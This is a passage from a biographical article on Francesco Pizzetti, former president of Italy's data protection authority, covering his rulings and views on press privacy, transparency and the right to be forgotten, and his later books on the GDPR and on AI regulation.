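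Siddi, by then the union's secretary, cited Pizzetti's point about the press law from the speech against the bill and called the bill a betrayal of constitutional memory, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The Overseas Press Club of America argued that the bill, which Parliament never passed, would leave the average citizen "more vulnerable to crime".

In 2011 Pizzetti's criticism shifted towards television. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he cited scholars who had spoken of a "pornography of grief" in the coverage of several murders and disappearances. He also said the Garante should not intervene where information from court files was plainly of public interest, especially if it concerned people in public office. In a statement carried by Blitz Quotidiano, Siddi later endorsed his call for journalists to take more responsibility but promised to resist any new gagging law.

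### Tax returns, public salaries and the "glass house"

In spring 2008 Italy's revenue agency put every taxpayer's 2005 return on its website. The board immediately asked it to suspend publication, and later ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully and must stop for good, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. Italian law already let people consult lists of taxpayers at local offices for a limited time, but online publication removed those limits of place and time.

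Soon afterwards the board allowed online publication of senior officials' pay and data on consultants hired by public bodies. Critics saw a double standard. Pizzetti replied in July 2008 that no law properly authorised the agency to publish the returns online, whereas a law required public bodies to publish much of the data on officials and consultants. He added that the agency had taken no precautions against people copying, altering or misusing the returns, while the other data appeared with new safeguards that the board had requested.

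The first reason is a good legal answer, since a regulator cannot forbid what a statute requires, but it does not explain why taxpayers deserve more privacy than officials. If Parliament had authorised the online returns, the only remaining question would have been safeguards, which the agency could have tried to provide through technical controls. A stronger distinction is that officials and consultants receive public money for public work, so citizens need the figures to judge how the state spends it. Pizzetti came close to making this distinction in 2010, when he said the Garante had held since 1997 that data protection did not prevent disclosure of Rai's use of public resources, including pay. But he still relied on the statute when a parliamentary committee wanted Rai to show fees in programmes' closing credits, answering that the law provided only for publication on the company's website.

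Pizzetti wanted what he called "good transparency", meaning that public bodies should choose what to publish according to the purpose of publishing it. This could mean publishing less, as when the board made the Puglia region remove lists of disabled people from its website. But he also complained that municipalities published too little about consultants, giving their names and fees without describing the work or how much effort it took, so readers could not judge whether the fees were reasonable. He suggested that Italy might put privacy and access to information under one authority, as the United Kingdom does.

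By 2010 a reform promoted by the civil service minister, Renato Brunetta, had made online transparency a central principle of public administration. Pizzetti warned that if transparency became an end in itself, officials would stop asking who needed the information, for how long and for what purpose. Anyone who had received a subsidy or disability support would have to accept that everyone could know about it. He called the result a monstrous "glass house", the dream of every dictatorship. Pizzetti was describing where the principle could lead without limits, and Brunetta's reform did not go nearly that far. In practice he proposed only that the Garante write guidelines in consultation with CIVIT, the new commission responsible for transparency. The Garante had to avoid even the suspicion that privacy was protecting corruption or waste.

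In an interview with La Stampa, summarised by Blitz Quotidiano, Pizzetti welcomed citizens reporting potholes and illegal building, but feared that distrust of institutions was producing a digital form of vigilantism.

### Old news, search engines and global rules

Search engines made both problems harder because they showed old articles and official documents out of context whenever someone searched for a name. In 2007 Pizzetti asked what a right to be forgotten could mean under these conditions. By the following summer the board had forbidden newspapers and magazines to leave items on their websites indefinitely once the items had lost their news value. Pizzetti also asked the presidents of both houses of Parliament to prevent parliamentary questions that were still online years later from harming the people named in them.

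Pizzetti did not claim to have settled whether an old article in a newspaper's online archive was still an exercise of press freedom or had become a historical document, subject to different data protection rules. The board decided case by case. It often told newspapers to hide a story from search engines when it judged that the public no longer had an interest in it, but rejected requests where the story was important and fairly recent.

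Pizzetti's 2010 definition of the right to be forgotten follows this practice. He thought the name misleading and defined it as the right to make one's personal data impossible to find when there was no current public interest in knowing it. Under this definition, an article can stay in a newspaper's archive while disappearing from search results, which restricts the press less than deletion and keeps the historical record. However, someone must still decide when public interest has ended, and an old story can become important again if the person in it later seeks office. Pizzetti admitted that the right was extremely difficult to enforce online.

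Pizzetti did not want to make internet companies responsible for everything their users posted. In February 2010 a Milan court convicted three Google executives of privacy offences over a user-uploaded video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. In an interview published by SceneDigitali as *Il Garante Privacy sulla sentenza di Milano* (2010), he called the ruling wrong and asked for new rules that did not amount to censorship.

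He was harder on Google when the company itself collected the data. In June 2010 he said that Google had unlawfully gathered information from unprotected wireless networks while mapping Italian cities for Street View, its street-level photography service. The Garante and many other European authorities were focusing on the case. He also raised concerns about Google Latitude, which let one user track another's location after obtaining consent through a single text message.

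National authorities had limited power over companies based abroad, and Pizzetti complained that firms from countries with weaker laws were competing unfairly in Italy. In his 2009 speech he called for "a new WTO", modelled on the World Trade Organization, to set rules for telecommunications networks, according to Blitz Quotidiano. He wanted it to protect users from the "bandits" of a digital Wild West and the internet's freedom from those who would stifle it. This was ambitious because WTO members accept binding rulings in trade disputes, and no international privacy body had similar authority. States also disagreed about what to protect. Even within Italy, Pizzetti said in 2010, nobody had found a convincing way to enforce copyright online without indiscriminately tracking people's activity.

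## Teaching and books on digital law after 2012

After Pizzetti's term at the Garante ended in June 2012, data protection became the main subject of his teaching and writing. He published a book on his board's work that year. By 2021 he had written or edited four more, most on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018.

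### Teaching and advisory posts

By November 2016 Pizzetti was full professor of constitutional law both in Turin and at LUISS, a private university in Rome, according to Orofino's (2016) review of *Privacy e il diritto europeo alla protezione dei dati personali*. In the CV published by COREP, Pizzetti wrote that in 2019 he co-chaired two master's courses on data protection, one at LUISS and one in Turin's law faculty. He also sat on the research ethics and bioethics committee of the National Research Council, Italy's largest public research body. He lists undated lectures for the European Commission, for the Council of Europe committee that oversees its data protection treaty, and for universities in Finland, Spain and Egypt.

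Pizzetti founded and directs *I diritti nella "rete" della rete* (roughly "rights in the 'net' of the net"), a series from the Turin publisher Giappichelli. His own books on European data protection law and on artificial intelligence appeared in it. A series director usually has a large say in which books are included, so their inclusion is not an outside endorsement.

On 21 April 2023, aged 76, Pizzetti joined a round table on data protection in Turin with Garante board member Agostino Ghiglia, the president of the city's bar association, and representatives of local industry and accountants. According to the event programme, Università di Torino's *La protezione dei dati personali e la transizione digitale* (2023), the law department used the event to present the fifth edition of its advanced course on data protection.

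### What he wrote and what he edited

Pizzetti edited *Sette anni di protezione dati in Italia* (2012), a 241-page volume described in its subtitle as an assessment of 2005–2012 and a look at the future. The library record lists four authors, with Giuseppe Chiaravalloti first. The board also had four members, and Chiaravalloti comes first among them alphabetically, so the authors are probably the board members. If so, the book is better evidence of what they thought they had achieved than of what they actually achieved.

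Pizzetti wrote both volumes of *Privacy e il diritto europeo alla protezione dei dati personali* himself. His CV dates them to 2017, but Orofino reviewed both in November 2016, and Pizzetti's later footnotes also give 2016. The longer volume, of 328 pages, begins with the differences between the American right to privacy and the European right to data protection. Pizzetti then distinguishes the contributions of the European Union from those of the Council of Europe, since readers often confuse the two organisations. Most of the rest compares the 1995 directive with the GDPR, term by term and principle by principle. He argues that the directive's principles survived in the GDPR, although legislators had settled them before most people used the internet, and that the authorities had kept the old concepts up to date in the meantime. The other volume, of 195 pages, contains a guide to the GDPR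 followed by the law's Italian text. Pizzetti calls the guide a "first analysis" because he thought the law's meaning would depend on how national authorities and companies applied it.

Orofino praised the pair as a footbridge between the old law and the new, and recommended them to companies and public bodies that had to prepare for May 2018. His review is a good guide to their contents, but he did not challenge any of Pizzetti's arguments.

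Pizzetti edited *Intelligenza artificiale, protezione dei dati personali e regolazione* (2018) and contributed a long essay, and twelve other authors wrote the rest. The book was out by 9 March 2018, when Giorio announced it on a Turin mailing list (*Privacy e intelligenza artificiale, testo a cura del prof. Pizzetti*, 2018). One contributor, a lawyer from Italy's competition authority, warned that neither law nor science had an agreed definition of artificial intelligence and that any description would soon be outdated (Angelini, in *Intelligenza artificiale e governance*). Pizzetti's own approach could be more philosophical. *Intelligenza artificiale e dati personali*, an engineering student's thesis (Friso, 2022), opens with a line from the book calling AI perhaps humanity's "fundamental dream", that of turning from creature into creator.

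Pizzetti gives the arguments in most detail in two shorter pieces from 2018. One is a journal article on supervisory authorities, which reprints his preface to a volume marking the Garante's twentieth anniversary. The other is the written version of a talk on the GDPR and artificial intelligence that he gave in Pisa in June, published in *Regolare la tecnologia*, edited by Mantelero and Poletti.

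His last known book, *Protezione dei dati personali in Italia tra GDPR e Codice novellato*, deals with Italy's Privacy Code as revised in 2018. Pizzetti edited the book and wrote all five chapters of its first part, which run to nearly 300 pages. Six other authors wrote one chapter each.

### Charter, regulation and national law

Pizzetti treats data protection law as a single system with several levels. The top level consists of two provisions that gained full force with the Lisbon Treaty. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises everyone's right to the protection of their personal data, and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to legislate to protect it. The next level consists of two laws that the EU adopted together in April 2016, the GDPR and Directive 2016/680, which covers police and criminal justice. National statutes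 form the lowest level. In Italy, Legislative Decree 101 of 2018 adapted the Privacy Code to the GDPR, and Legislative Decree 51 of the same year implemented the police directive.

In the book on the revised Code, Pizzetti explains why the right to data protection needed both an EU regulation and an EU directive. When governments agreed the Lisbon Treaty, they attached a declaration that police and judicial work might require its own data protection rules. A directive suited this work because it sets common aims and leaves each state to write the detailed law, whereas a regulation binds everyone directly.

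The GDPR applies directly to Italian companies, which under the 1995 directive had to obey the national Privacy Code. The Code now only fills the gaps the GDPR leaves. In the Pisa essay, Pizzetti goes further and argues that national data protection laws no longer rest on the sovereignty of national legislatures, but only on powers that the GDPR assigns to them. Judges and authorities must therefore always read the Code in conformity with EU law. Article 22 of Decree 101, which Pizzetti later called the Code's "fundamental rule", requires this.

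His practical conclusion is sound, since EU law prevails over a conflicting national rule. He does not need the claim about sovereignty to support it. An Italian legislative decree is valid because Parliament delegated the power to make it, and the primacy of EU law is enough to explain the limits on its content.

Pizzetti's journal article sets out how much the GDPR leaves to the states:

- They may adjust some rules. A state can, for example, lower the age at which children consent to online services from 16 to as little as 13, or add conditions for the use of genetic, biometric and health data.
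- They must pass other rules, above all those that set up the supervisory authority and give it enough money, staff and equipment.
- They regulate certain fields themselves within the GDPR's principles, including journalism, access to official documents, employment, research and the records of churches.

From this he concluded that commentators had overrated how uniform the new law would be. Dianora Poletti emphasised the opposite tendency in her introduction to the Pisa volume. She accepted that the GDPR often refers matters to national law, but thought that national legislatures would inevitably matter less as the authorities gained importance. The two views are compatible, because a parliament can keep many formal powers while the authorities make most of the important decisions. Pizzetti noted that Decree 101 had greatly increased the Garante's powers to write rules.

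One item on Pizzetti's list of member states' duties is doubtful. He wrote that the GDPR fixes only maximum fines and leaves the states to define the minimums. The regulation does set only maximums, but it does not require national parliaments to set minimums, and supervisory authorities decide the amount in each case.

He was more persuasive about old statutes. The GDPR overrides conflicting national rules except in areas where it permits exceptions, and in those areas national rules passed after it apply. It was unclear whether a rule Italy had passed years earlier, under the directive, still applied if it fell within one of those areas. Pizzetti thought it unsafe to assume that such rules remained in force, and he wanted Parliament to confirm or repeal them.

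His main example was the Privacy Code's criminal penalties, which he considered more extensive than those of any other European country. The GDPR contains none but lets states have them. He preferred to drop criminal penalties except for truly dangerous conduct, a view consistent with his opposition as president to criminal penalties for journalists. Decree 101 moved partly in that direction. In his introduction to the book on the revised Code, Pizzetti cites Federica Resta's chapter on criminal law, which found that the decree kept criminal offences but used them more selectively and relied more on administrative penalties.

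### A wider task for supervisory authorities

According to Pizzetti, an authority such as the Garante mainly protected individuals under the directive, often at their request. The GDPR places more responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must assess the risks before using the data, choose safeguards to match, and be able to prove at any time that it complies. If its assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the authority before going ahead.

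The authority's own work changes as a result. It approves industry codes, takes part in certification, advises parliament and government, and follows developments in technology and business even when nobody has complained. Pizzetti attached most importance to the authority's duty under Article 57 to make the public aware of risks, rules and rights. He reasoned that a body with a duty to inform everyone no longer serves only the people whose data is at stake, and that data protection had become a general interest of European society as well as an individual right.

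He supported this with the rules on data breaches, such as the theft or accidental loss of customer records. A controller must report a breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high or the authority orders it to. Pizzetti argued that if the law were chiefly about individual rights, these duties would be reversed, and controllers would always have to tell the people affected first.

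The same rules have a simpler explanation than Pizzetti's ingenious one. People warned about every minor breach would soon ignore the warnings, while an authority can read every report and decide which breaches are serious. Both notification duties also depend on the risk to individuals, which suggests that the authority receives the reports on their behalf. Another change seems to count against him too, because the GDPR replaced the public registers of data processing that authorities kept under the directive with records kept by controllers. Pizzetti replied that a central register suited a world in which uses of data changed slowly, and that it had become a bureaucratic exercise. That explains why the EU dropped the register, but not why the change should be a sign of a stronger public interest.

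He also wavered on what the shift means for individuals. In the journal article he wrote that their position, though formally central, ends up in the background. In the Pisa essay he insisted that their rights and the practical means of using them remain fundamental, and that controllers must build those means into their systems from the start. The Pisa view fits the GDPR better, because the regulation gives people more rights than the directive did.

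Pizzetti argued that Parliament had to respond to all this by giving the Garante more resources and setting clearer rules on its relations with other regulators, especially in telecommunications. He considered it a serious mistake to think that the Garante could adapt through new guidelines and habits while the old Code stayed in force. He also suggested better-defined requirements for board members and a more transparent selection procedure than the one under which he had joined in 2005, although Parliament would still elect the members.

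In a rare criticism of the institution he had led, Pizzetti recalled in the article that the Garante began issuing guidelines in the second half of the 2000s, during his presidency, despite considerable resistance, some of it internal. The GDPR later made guidelines a standard tool of the board of all the EU's data protection authorities.

### Artificial intelligence and the chain of processing

In the Pisa essay, Pizzetti wrote that the GDPR was in some ways born "old". The European authorities had set out their ideas for it in 2009, and the European Commission proposed it in 2012. Cloud computing was not yet widespread then, powerful processors were expensive, and few people outside the field discussed artificial intelligence. By the time the law applied in 2018, its assumptions about how organisations use data were out of date.

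The picture was of one controller who plans an operation, assesses its risks and answers for it. AI more often involves what Pizzetti calls a "chain of processing". One company collects vast amounts of data for many purposes and passes some of it to another, which uses it to develop a learning program. A manufacturer then installs the program in a machine, which gathers more data from its user and often from people nearby. A voice-controlled speaker, for instance, may pick up the words of a visitor who neither bought it nor switched it on.

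Pizzetti thought the GDPR's category of joint controllers, who share responsibility, was of little use here. Joint controllers decide together on the purposes and means of a single operation, while the companies in a chain each decide separately, for their own purposes, and may know little about what happened to the data before it reached them. These companies are not processors either, because a processor handles data on a controller's behalf under contract.

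Yet the GDPR's chapter on individual rights relies on such links. A person can move their data from one service to another, which works only if the two services use compatible formats. When someone has false information corrected or deleted, the controller must notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. People subject to fully automated decisions also have rights, including the right to some information about the logic behind those decisions. Pizzetti concluded that the law was advanced on rights but backward on duties. It gives people rights that depend on several companies, but defines each company's obligations as though it worked alone.

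He thought the law still applied to AI. Each company in the chain that decides how to use personal data is a controller and has all of a controller's duties, including designing data protection into its systems. But the GDPR does not cover data that nobody can connect to a person. In the journal article, Pizzetti proposed that authorities and scholars extend their attention to all kinds of data, and to AI that analyses anonymous information. This would have little effect without new legislation, because a supervisory authority cannot give orders about data outside its remit.

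He proposed codes of conduct to address the gap between rights and duties. Under the GDPR, associations of controllers can draft a code for their sector and submit it to the national authority, and the Commission can give a code force throughout the EU. He described an approved code as a kind of annex to the GDPR for that sector. It could set out how companies along the chain pass on corrections, what they tell users and which technical standards they share.

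Codes of conduct do not fully solve this problem. Companies join them voluntarily, and a monitoring body can suspend a member, but suspension does not in itself stop the member from using data. An AI chain also crosses industries, so a code written by device makers would not bind the company that collected the data. Pizzetti compared these codes with the rules of conduct that the Garante promotes under the revised Privacy Code. The Garante's rules have more force because data processing that breaches them is unlawful, but they apply only in fields that the GDPR leaves to member states. Much commercial AI falls outside those fields.

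### The revised Code and the call for active regulators

Pizzetti returned to the problem in the last chapter he wrote for the book on the revised Code, and said that the previous four had been leading up to it. He called the Code an opportunity half taken, and asked whether the same was true of the GDPR. In his *Introduzione*, he explains that the GDPR has to build the trust people need before they will hand over their data, so that Europe can compete with the United States and China in AI without giving up its values. The link between protection and trust comes from the GDPR's preamble. Whether stronger protection makes European companies more competitive is an economic question that legal analysis cannot answer.

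He asked the Garante's new board, in office from 2020 to 2027, to apply existing rules actively and to work closely with its European counterparts. He also hoped that the authorities would regularly publish a joint European overview of personal data, with guiding criteria that could be ethical as well as legal. In his view, legislators could change the law once the situation had settled. He had taken the same position as president on lighter rules for companies. For AI, this approach leaves unelected bodies to decide how far old rules apply to new technology. Raffaele Bifulco's chapter in the book addresses this difficulty by examining the limits, including constitutional ones, on using codes to make the rules flexible.

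The authors had finished most of their chapters by early 2020, but Pizzetti admitted that problems of his own had delayed publication. In the meantime, the EU's Court of Justice had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, so the chapter on international transfers was out of date on that point when the book appeared. According to the announcement by Alovisio (2021), in *GDPR tra competizione e sviluppo tecnologico*, the Garante's vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, gave the closing remarks at the online launch on 24 March 2021. Giuseppe D'Acquisto, a Garante official who had written a chapter, also spoke.

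The European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence the following month, and the EU adopted it in June 2024 as the AI Act. It gives separate duties to those who develop AI systems and those who use them, which partly supplies the division of responsibility that Pizzetti had found missing from the GDPR. *Intelligenza artificiale e protezione dei dati personali* (Falletta and Marsano, 2024) examines for Italian readers how the two laws fit together. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, and in July 2026 the Garante gave its opinion on a draft decree that would set the powers of the national authorities under the AI Act.
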